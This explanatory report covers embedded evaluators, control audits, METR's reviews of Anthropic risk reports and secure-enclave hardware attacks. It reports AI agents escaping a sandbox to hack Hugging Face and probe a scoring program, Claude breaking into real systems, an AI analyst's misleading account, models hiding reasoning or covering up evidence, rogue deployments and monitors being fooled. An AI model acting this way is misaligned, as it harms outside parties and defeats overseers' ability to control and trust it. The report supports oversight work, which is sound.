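The danger from the research model depends on how the company uses and monitors it. The company could reproduce the relevant systems for a remote evaluator, but the copy would soon be out of date because the company keeps fine-tuning its models, connecting them to new tools and changing its monitors. The evaluator would also have trouble checking that the copy had ever matched the original.

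Staff know things that nobody has written down. For example, a policy may require someone to review every alert, while the engineers on duty close most of them unread. Evaluators who sit near those engineers can watch them work, ask questions and compare the answers with the logs. Remote evaluators can also interview staff, but Charnock and colleagues expect follow-up questions to take less effort onsite, particularly when the answers are sensitive.

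Advocates of onsite access also argue that it can be safer than remote access. A remote evaluator who reads activations or fine-tunes the model needs credentials that work over the internet, and a thief who stole them could try to copy the weights or remove the safeguards. METR's *Updates* mention that attackers stole one of its API keys in 2026, though the key was for public models and METR believes the thieves reached nothing sensitive. Onsite evaluators can work on the company's laptops in a locked room, which helps against hackers but doesn't stop evaluators from remembering what they read.

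### Systems, staff and documents

Suppose the developer claims that a monitor covers everything the research model does and that an engineer reviews each alert within an hour. Embedded evaluators could read the alert log and past incident reports, and ask engineers to demonstrate how they handle an alert. They could also run harmless test activity through the live system to see whether an alert appears and how long someone takes to open it. This test could reveal problems that don't appear in the log, such as an alert left unopened for two days when the log shows prompt reviews.

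Each source of evidence has drawbacks. Live tests can set off false alarms or disrupt real work. The developer could label the evaluators' activity to prevent this, but staff who can see the label will know which alerts are tests. Employees may choose their words more carefully when an evaluator is present, or move sensitive conversations elsewhere. Documents create a legal risk because a court can demand them. For example, a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

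Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. If evaluators ask for more, the developer should agree unless it can give them a specific reason to refuse.

A fixed-length visit is easy to plan but may end just as the evaluators find something. A visit that lasts until they have answered the agreed questions avoids this problem, but its cost is hard to predict. Between visits, the developer can change its models and monitors without outside evaluators present. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a continuous presence, with targeted investigations after serious incidents.

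Where evaluators are too scarce for that, the paper suggests regular visits, and extra ones after agreed triggers such as a major increase in capability or the failure of a safety control. Evaluators would depend on the developer to report many of these triggers. Unannounced visits would give a better picture of ordinary conditions, but the developer would need to have laptops, supervisors and security checks ready at short notice.

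OpenMined and the AI research lab Transluce each published proposals for embedded assessments in 2026. Charnock and colleagues credit them with starting to identify technical priorities and pilot methods. Citing Transluce's proposal, they say evaluators with inside access could study whether a model's chain of thought remains a reliable sign of harmful behaviour and whether training rewards a model for exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task.

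### Protecting secrets, as banks and nuclear plants do

Resident inspectors are common in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at every nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, keeps staff permanently at US banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, arguing that a large bank knows its risks better than any outside observer. Clubic reports that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a regulator can require a bank to admit its examiners, while AI developers currently choose whether to invite evaluators and on what terms.

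Inspectors in these industries work under limits that protect their hosts. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank gives the inspectors a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, sends its safeguards inspectors to agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities. The host country must approve each inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets, and may have its own representatives accompany the inspectors.

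Charnock and colleagues propose similar protections for AI developers. The developer would vet evaluators before they arrive and have them sign confidentiality agreements. It would issue them company laptops, give them access only to the systems they need, log what they do, and seat them away from unrelated projects. It could also forbid them to take copies offsite, and it could have lawyers review their notes or a third party hold the notes.

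None of this erases what evaluators remember. The remaining protection is a cooling-off period, during which a former evaluator may not take certain jobs. US law bars some senior bank examiners, for one year after they leave, from paid work for a bank they supervised. That rule mainly discourages examiners from going easy on a future employer, and it wouldn't stop them from joining a rival bank. To protect an AI developer's secrets, the ban would have to cover its competitors, as Charnock and colleagues suggest.

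A one-year ban on working for competitors could be quite effective because the field moves so fast. Bucknall and colleagues cite a rate of improvement at which the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by almost two-thirds in a year, so many of today's methods would be much less valuable by the time the ban ended. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator under strong restrictions could in some respects pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to leave for a competitor immediately.

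### The first assessments

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). An Anthropic employee initiated the exercise. According to METR (2026), Anthropic received a 26-page report, while only some METR staff saw even a redacted version. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI. The evaluators found previously unknown weaknesses in both companies' monitoring, though METR says that Anthropic has fixed some of the weaknesses found in its systems and that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report.

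A more urgent assessment followed an incident in July 2026. During a test of hacking skill, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that was never intended for release.

METR had already called for independent researchers to investigate serious incidents, including what drove the misbehaviour and how training had produced it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI allowed a narrower investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They looked mostly at events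 between 7 and 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat.

The team could not query the prototype because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The team also could not directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used to coordinate, and they estimated that the transcripts left out about 10% of the agents' activity. They still concluded that one of the agents' main motivations was to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

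To read the whole message board in six days, each of the three investigators would have had to get through more than two entries a second, eight hours a day. The team instead relied on AI agents, which used about $400,000 worth of computing at OpenAI's expense. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that most of this analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. In one case an AI analyst failed to say clearly that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive, and the investigators called its account "substantially misleading".

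The same readers disagreed about the value of the exercise. One objected that the team could answer only a fixed list of seven questions, which did not include why the behaviour arose. Another thought it much better than OpenAI's account alone. OpenAI had planned only a two-day visit but invited the team back twice to fill gaps in the data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the outside analysis ran to 91 pages and the company's own to 37.

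### Two versions of employee-like access

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host embedded evaluators with ongoing access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then pledged to give evaluators employee-like access too. The agreements that followed are quite different from each other.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes their access as broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment (making models act as their developers intend). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*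 (2026). METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions.

Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because it fears leaks by evaluators who may also work for other companies. Withholding it could matter for safety, because a new architecture might give a model more control over its written chain of thought, which monitors read for signs of trouble. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to measure whether this happens. If the research model had such an architecture, METR might notice the effect in its tests without learning the cause. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

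Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic places other evaluators on two lower tiers, and newer partners start with less access and less freedom to publish until they show they can keep secrets and do the work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is on the lowest tier and carries out targeted reviews with whatever access Anthropic chooses to give.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. thezvi collected the announcements, which describe a separate task for each.

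| Evaluator | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
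| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | Training runs, which it will help to monitor and debug | Model internals, which it will study with its own software |

Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks, and it and OpenAI intend to add about eight more in early 2027. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but it had proposed a broader survey that would have included internal incidents.

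thezvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of what Altman promised. The evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, they can speak only to certain staff, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the agreements as a retreat from the pledge. OpenAI says that it developed the arrangements with the evaluators' input, to balance deep access with security and confidentiality, and that the industry has yet to standardise such assessments.

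Anthropic's agreement gives evaluators access to everything except a list of exclusions, while OpenAI's agreements give them access only to what each task needs. OpenAI's approach is closer to structured transparency, because an evaluator who never sees unrelated projects can't leak them. But the main argument for embedding evaluators was that they could discover problems nobody had thought to ask about, and a narrow task makes that less likely. An Apollo researcher who came across a problem outside the four agreed claims might have no way to pursue it.

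### Small teams, rival developers and commercial ties

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. Large banks, he said, get teams of resident examiners with rotating staff and decades of examined process behind them. Six newcomers with employee-level access would also face as many documents as employees do, and would spend most of their time keeping up. He would rather have the arrangement than not, but regards it as a pilot whose findings cover only what the team had time to examine.

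The March exercise suggests that even one person can find real problems in three weeks. It gives much less reason to believe an evaluator who finds nothing, since a problem may be in a system that nobody had time to examine. Charnock and colleagues expect demand to increase the supply of evaluators. Money is becoming less of a constraint for at least one evaluator, METR, which raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

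Growth won't solve the problem of evaluators who work for rivals. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a cooling-off period doesn't help when an organisation assesses two competitors at the same time. METR separates its teams to address this. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing.

That separation weakens another safeguard. Evaluators who spend months beside a developer's staff may become too sympathetic to them, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that co-workers outside the embedded team should periodically review their findings. But the more strictly METR separates its teams, the less those reviewers can see. Rotating new people into the embedded team would also help, but each new person would have to learn the developer's systems and would eventually leave knowing its secrets.

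Money can compromise independence more directly. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with its AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A harsh report could therefore cost Accenture more than the assessment fee. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer with which they have other significant business. Goodfire's position at OpenAI raises a similar concern. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work.

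METR takes no funding from the large AI companies, though it accepts free access to their models. Critics doubt its independence for different reasons. Some, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, consider it too close to Anthropic because both have ties to the AI safety movement. A LessWrong reader worried that METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill, since the company could choose not to invite it to the next investigation.

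Anthropic agrees that developers shouldn't pay their evaluators indefinitely, and says that the government or a dedicated fund should eventually cover the cost. Anthropic would then stop paying Accenture directly for its assessments, but this change wouldn't end their other business together.

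## The case for auditing the developer's controls over unreleased models

An audit of controls requires the developer to disclose less than an embedded assessment does. The developer already has procedures for keeping an unreleased model safe, such as risk reviews, limits on permissions and monitoring. An auditor checks whether those procedures make sense and whether staff follow them, then publishes an opinion. The overseer relies on that opinion and doesn't need to see the model.

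Shareholders can't inspect a company's ledgers themselves, so they have long relied on accounting firms to do it and give an opinion on the accounts. Brundage and colleagues, whose proposal AVERI led, want a similar profession for AI. They argue that publishing more information would not be enough, because many details of safety and security are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. Companies already show such secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers, who look for security weaknesses by trying to break in.

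Depending on the audit, auditors in this proposal could examine model internals, training processes and governance records, and interview staff. The model would stay hidden from the overseer and the public, though auditors could sometimes see it.

### What an auditor's opinion means

An auditor needs criteria, the standards to judge against. An auditor could check whether a risk officer signed a review before a certain date, but not whether the research model is "responsibly managed", because two competent auditors might disagree about what that means.

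The auditor then gathers evidence. A manager's description of a procedure is weak evidence. A document written when the procedure was carried out is better, and an automatic computer record is usually better still, if the people being audited can't edit it.

A control can fail in its design or in its operation. An auditor tests the design by asking whether the control would prevent the harm if everyone followed it, and tests the operation by checking whether the control worked over a period of months. Anthropic has disclosed a failure of operation. It built classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, and first deployed models with them in May 2025. But the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). An auditor who read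 only the design documents could have approved the control, but checking a few contractor conversations for the classifiers' results would probably have revealed the gap at once.

An auditor's opinion can also give either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the level used in a financial audit, the auditor collects enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely and states that the control operated effectively. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, much of it asking questions and looking for anomalies, and states only that nothing suggested the control had failed. Neither is a guarantee, and a reader who mistakes limited assurance for reasonable assurance may think the auditor tested far more than they did.

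### Testing one control

Suppose the developer requires a signed risk review before any internal model gets wider permissions. The research model can edit code, and its engineers now want to let it start training runs by itself.

The auditor first looks for ways around the rule that a model needs a signed review before it gets wider permissions. If "wider permissions" covers access to new systems but not the number of copies running at once, a team could multiply what the model can do by running more copies, without any review. The signature means little if it comes from the manager who wants the permission. The auditor also checks whether software blocks the change until the review is signed, or whether engineers have to remember to get it signed.

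To test whether the controls work in practice, the auditor needs a list of every occasion in the past six months when someone widened a model's permissions. The list should come from the system that controls access, because the risk team's folder of reviews covers only the changes that somebody reviewed. The auditor then picks changes at random from the list and asks for the records behind each one.

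| Record | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|
| Access log | Which model received the permission, who granted it and when |
| Signed risk review | Whether the signer had the authority to approve the change, and signed before it took effect |
| Test results behind the review | Whether they cover the same version of the model and the same permission |
| Conditions set by the reviewer | Whether staff carried them out, for example by adding a monitor |
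| Emergency exceptions | Who allowed the change without a review, and whether a review followed |

If a change to a model's permissions has no signed review, nobody may have done one, or someone may have done it but failed to file it or later deleted it. The auditor can't tell which from the gap alone, but counts every case as a failure of the control because the developer can't show that the control worked. A thorough review signed the day after the change is also a failure, since the model had the permission for a day without a signed review. To find out whether the model did any harm in either case, the auditor would have to look at what it did with the permission.

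The formula for random checks of a proof also applies here. If 5% of the 5,000 changes in a log are unreviewed, an auditor who picks 59 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If the auditor finds exactly one, the true rate could be as high as about 8%, or some 390 changes. But if engineers skipped the review only five times in 5,000, a sample of 59 would miss all five about 94% of the time. Because random sampling is good at finding careless habits but poor at finding a single deliberate evasion, auditors also choose some items by risk, such as every change that involves the most capable model.

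### AVERI's four assurance levels

An auditor's opinion deserves less trust if the auditor had to take the company's word for the facts. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on this basis with four AI Assurance Levels, which range from time-limited audits at AAL-1 to continuous verification at AAL-4.

AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes fewer of the company's statements on trust, and assesses risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

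The auditor assumes less at AAL-3 and less again at AAL-4, where it can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and call for research and early pilots. When checking the permissions rule, an AAL-1 auditor might accept the access log as the developer supplied it, but an AAL-4 auditor would have to establish that nobody had altered the log or granted permissions outside it.

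Audit opinions on AI also go out of date faster than those on annual accounts. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one stops being true. If an auditor approved the research model's monitoring on the assumption that the model couldn't start training runs, the approval would lapse on the day the model gained permission to start them.

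They also worry that a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor could shop around for a lenient one, so they propose standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties and other ways to pay for audits. They want an "auditor of auditors" like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American public companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

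### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has published some of the closest equivalents to such audits. Anthropic writes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR reviews the argument. METR grades the evidence and reasoning behind each main claim and says whether it agrees, but it doesn't give formal assurance as an accountant would.

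Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later take on under its own safety policy. The report concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and samples of Anthropic's test data. They also interviewed key employees and had Anthropic complete a checklist of assumptions, though they couldn't publish the answers.

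METR found the pilot's redactions justified and agreed that the risk was low. It was less convinced that Opus 4 was unable to hide its reasoning, because a model may not need to write down a simple misaligned thought. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, and Anthropic had revised its report to address many of the others.

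The next review, in March 2026, covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and showed METR five passages that it kept from the public. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, this time that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but they had two major objections to the argument. Opus 4.6 might have recognised that it was being tested, which would weaken the evidence that it had no dangerous goals. Anthropic also had little evidence of the limits of what the model could do by itself.

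Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees for those limits. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five first answered that this was likely or already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. In March, METR accepted that all five had changed their answers but worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

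The count was wrong. While reviewing another Anthropic report, on the risk that AI automates research and development, METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) considered this a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct its report. An auditor who had read the original replies in March would probably have noticed the missing answer, but METR had received only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

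The survey also had a flaw in its answer options that recounting the responses could not fix. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance would all have chosen it, and Anthropic would have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold.

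METR said it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. An auditor of the research model would have no record of public use, so the developer's own evidence would have to be much better.

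Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers an unreleased model, Model 2, and describes a review that takes place before Anthropic deploys a model internally. METR reviewed two sections of the report, with very different levels of access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but made no redactions.

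The section on automated research received much closer scrutiny. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes an 11-week investigation at Anthropic that covered three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR reported that employees using the most capable internal model believed it made them about 12 times as productive. That figure came from informal polls and interviews, and METR had warned in its earlier review that people judge such effects poorly.

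METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing.

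### A report on four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report assessed four companies together. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on which secrets to disclose, and then wrote a public report.

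METR asked whether the companies' own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it withstand serious efforts to stop it. METR expected such deployments to become harder to stop within months.

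The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements. But any company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. The companies could also redact or anonymise their own non-public information, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

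METR acknowledges that needing good relationships with the companies influenced its choices. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor important to the assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It stands by the conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to hold companies robustly to account.

### Good records of weak controls

A control can work as designed and still be too weak. When METR reviewed the sabotage report for Opus 4.6, Anthropic's monitoring covered about 10% of activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. An auditor could have found that the monitor worked every time on the activity it covered. METR recommended raising coverage to nearly 100%.

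Testing a control by attacking it can show whether it is strong enough. During three weeks inside Anthropic, a METR researcher acted as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. But METR (2026) adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Paperwork alone could not have supported these findings or METR's conclusion that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

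Auditors can judge whether controls are adequate only if they have a standard, and AI has few agreed standards. Anthropic wrote the threshold that METR thinks its models may have crossed, and updated it in its August report. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appears to have been crossed. A developer and its reviewer can share the same data and still disagree about what a phrase like that means. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own measures and criteria, which would stop a developer from choosing an easy standard but could make different auditors' opinions hard to compare.

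Most outside review still depends on the developer's consent. The White House accord, in which six companies pledged to use an outside auditor or evaluator, is voluntary. Anthropic's governance lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of the August report. The trust had not done so when thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, urged it to request one next time.

The auditor also depends on the developer's records, which can be incomplete even when nobody is hiding anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and disclosed three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while gathering records for METR, and found a fourth break-in, which an early version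 of Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

METR's request helped expose the gap, which is a good argument for outside review. But METR had reviewed the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 in March, two months after the break-in and five months before anyone at Anthropic identified it. METR had based some of its confidence on the absence of major incidents during the model's weeks of public use. The January break-in happened in testing, so it doesn't contradict that observation, but it shows that a serious incident can be recorded in a company's files for months without appearing in the evidence a reviewer receives.

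The research model makes this problem worse because it works on the company's own computers. A model with enough access could alter the records of what it did. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and it wants companies to protect their logging tools as security-critical infrastructure. For the permissions rule, the developer could send a copy of each log entry to a separate system that neither the model nor the developer's engineers can edit, and the auditor could compare the two copies. Even then, if the developer never entered a model in its access system, the auditor would have no entries for that model to sample in either copy.

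## Can the hardware and its maker be relied on?

An auditor who checks a developer's controls has to trust the developer's records. An enclave lets the overseer trust a chip instead, and advocates of enclaves consider the remaining risk small. Critics reply that the overseer must still trust companies with a stake in the result. Chip makers sell to AI developers, and some developers own the machines on which outsiders test their models.

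### What the guarantee assumes

The research model and its test stay secret, and the score is true, only if three conditions hold. Trask and colleagues stress the first.

- The operator and the chip maker do not collude.
- The secret keys in the chip, and the keys the maker uses to vouch for them, do not leak.
- The hardware and the trusted software have no flaw that an attacker can exploit.

The guarantee can fail if the chip maker helps the operator cheat, or if the operator can extract the chip's keys by itself. As an invented example, suppose an evaluator sees a 10% chance that the operator would cheat if it could, and a 1% chance that the chip maker would help. If the two are independent, the risk of collusion is 1 in 1,000. But if a dishonest operator also had a 50% chance of extracting the keys by itself, the total risk would be about 5%, or fifty times as high. This is why the dispute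 depends so much on whether the operator needs an accomplice.

Some critics also worry about governments. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, points out that outsiders can't rule out a backdoor in the processor or the attestation system. A spy agency working with the manufacturer could issue valid attestations for a fake enclave and trick someone into sending secrets to it, though this wouldn't necessarily let the agency read a genuine enclave that was already running. If the overseer belongs to a government with influence over the chip maker, this is a greater risk to the developer than to the evaluator.

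### When the developer runs the machine

A cloud company usually has little to gain from reading a customer's data and would lose business if it were caught. In an AI inspection, the company being inspected may also run the hardware. It already has the weights, so using its hardware doesn't expose them further, but it may want to see the test questions or raise the score.

A developer that owns the data centre can open the machine. If it runs the cloud service, it also controls the hypervisor, the program that divides one computer into several virtual ones. If it runs the attestation service, it may not need to attack the enclave, because it could tell the evaluator that a bad report is good. The evaluator can easily prevent this by checking the report on its own.

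Google had all three roles in the Gemini pilots, but Intel and NVIDIA made the processors. That separation would largely disappear if a developer tested a model on its own chips. Google describes such a design for Private AI Compute, a service that handles users' AI requests. AMD technology protects the servers that receive the requests, but the model runs on Google's own AI processors, with a Google security chip called Titan. The design may protect users well against hackers, but an evaluator who distrusted Google would have no other company's assurance about the machines that run the model.

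It also matters who owns the software. The Stanford group Hazy Research ran a demonstration on protected NVIDIA chips in Microsoft's cloud. The group's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) acknowledges that the demonstration required trust in Microsoft, because some of the code that ran the virtual machine was closed. A customer could avoid this by using open code or supplying its own.

### Systemic and introduced risks

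Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) distinguishes systemic risks, which come with the components that every enclave user buys, from introduced risks, which come from how someone puts a particular system together. Systemic risks include a flaw in the processor, a stolen attestation key, a component tampered with before delivery, and a mathematical breakthrough that defeats the encryption. Introduced risks include leaving an enclave in debugging mode, or letting too many people change the rules for unlocking the weights.

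The parties can do much more about introduced risks than about systemic ones. They can review the design, hire people to attack it and fix the flaws they find. For systemic risks, they mostly have to watch for announcements and install the vendor's fixes quickly. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic repeat the research organisation RAND's recommendation that the model's owner also employ experts to search for unknown flaws in the components.

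The key that decrypts the weights is an example of an introduced risk. The developer could store it in the cloud company's key service and allow only the approved enclave to use it. But anyone who took over the developer's cloud account could edit that rule, and the cloud company could bypass it. Running the key service inside the enclave removes this weakness but takes more engineering. The evaluator has the same choice for the key that decrypts its questions.

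Old versions of the enclave program are another hazard. If the parties replace a flawed version but the key service still accepts it, an attacker can run it, exploit the flaw and obtain the weights. The parties therefore have to withdraw permission from every version they retire.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Intel sells two enclave technologies for servers. SGX protects a single program, and TDX protects a whole virtual machine, as does AMD's SEV-SNP. An AI evaluation normally combines one of these with NVIDIA's protection for the GPU.

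Academic researchers have broken all of them to some degree since autumn 2025. Most of the details below come from The Hacker News (2025) and its later *Confidential Computing* coverage. DDR4 and DDR5 are the older and newer generations of server memory.

| Attack | Products | What the attacker needs | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (autumn 2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical access and a $50 device | Corrupted or replayed encrypted memory |
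| WireTap (October 2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical access | Extracted an attestation key |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Physical access, control of the operating system and equipment costing under $1,000 | Extracted secret keys, including attestation keys |
| StackWarp (January 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host server's software | Ran malicious code inside a protected machine |
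| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Brief physical access, control of the server's software and a device costing under $200 | Took full control of protected machines on TDX and forged attestations, with more limited effects on AMD |
| Mior and Skyfall (November 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor and, for Mior, of the start-up software | Read protected data; Mior also altered memory and forged attestations |

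TEE.fail is especially serious for AI evaluation because it could let a developer read the evaluator's questions while all the evaluator's checks passed. The researchers took attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker could use such keys to compromise NVIDIA's GPU protection and run AI workloads without any enclave. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

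Earlier research put the cost of equipment for intercepting memory traffic at around $170,000, but a technician could now buy the parts with a month's pay. The fall in price matters mainly because a technician might be dishonest, since a developer that can afford its own data centres could already afford the equipment.

An attacker can use StackWarp, Mior and Skyfall without opening the machine, so a cloud company's security guards would not protect against them. The attacker does need privileged control of the server, which its operator has by default.

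Attestation can also fail without anyone breaking a chip, because it identifies the software an enclave is running but not the server the enclave is on. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. None stopped an attacker from diverting data to a compromised machine while the connection appeared to go to a legitimate one. An evaluator that had chosen a trustworthy data centre could therefore send its questions somewhere else without knowing it.

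### Why chip makers exclude physical attacks

Intel and AMD usually repair flaws that an attacker can exploit through software. Intel (2026) released firmware in August to fix TDX flaws it rated high severity. AMD planned to send server makers its platform updates for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, so machines could remain exposed for weeks after the researchers disclosed the flaws.

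An evaluator can avoid an outdated server by comparing its attestation report with a signed reference from Intel, as Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* recommends. This check does not protect against someone who has already extracted a valid key from an updated machine.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, meaning that Intel does not promise that SGX and TDX will stop them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same of SEV-SNP and that AMD plans no fix. Both companies gave similar answers about DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. AMD has made at least one exception, issuing updates in December 2025 for a different flaw that requires physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes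 those updates as an extra precaution.

The reason for the exclusion is partly technical. Cloud servers have so much memory that, to protect all of it, the designers left out a check that encrypted data is the latest version. DDRop exploits this omission, and its discoverers say no simple software patch can fix it. The exclusion also suits most customers. A hospital that rents a server mainly worries about hackers and curious employees, and can reasonably assume the cloud company won't dismantle the machine to read its records.

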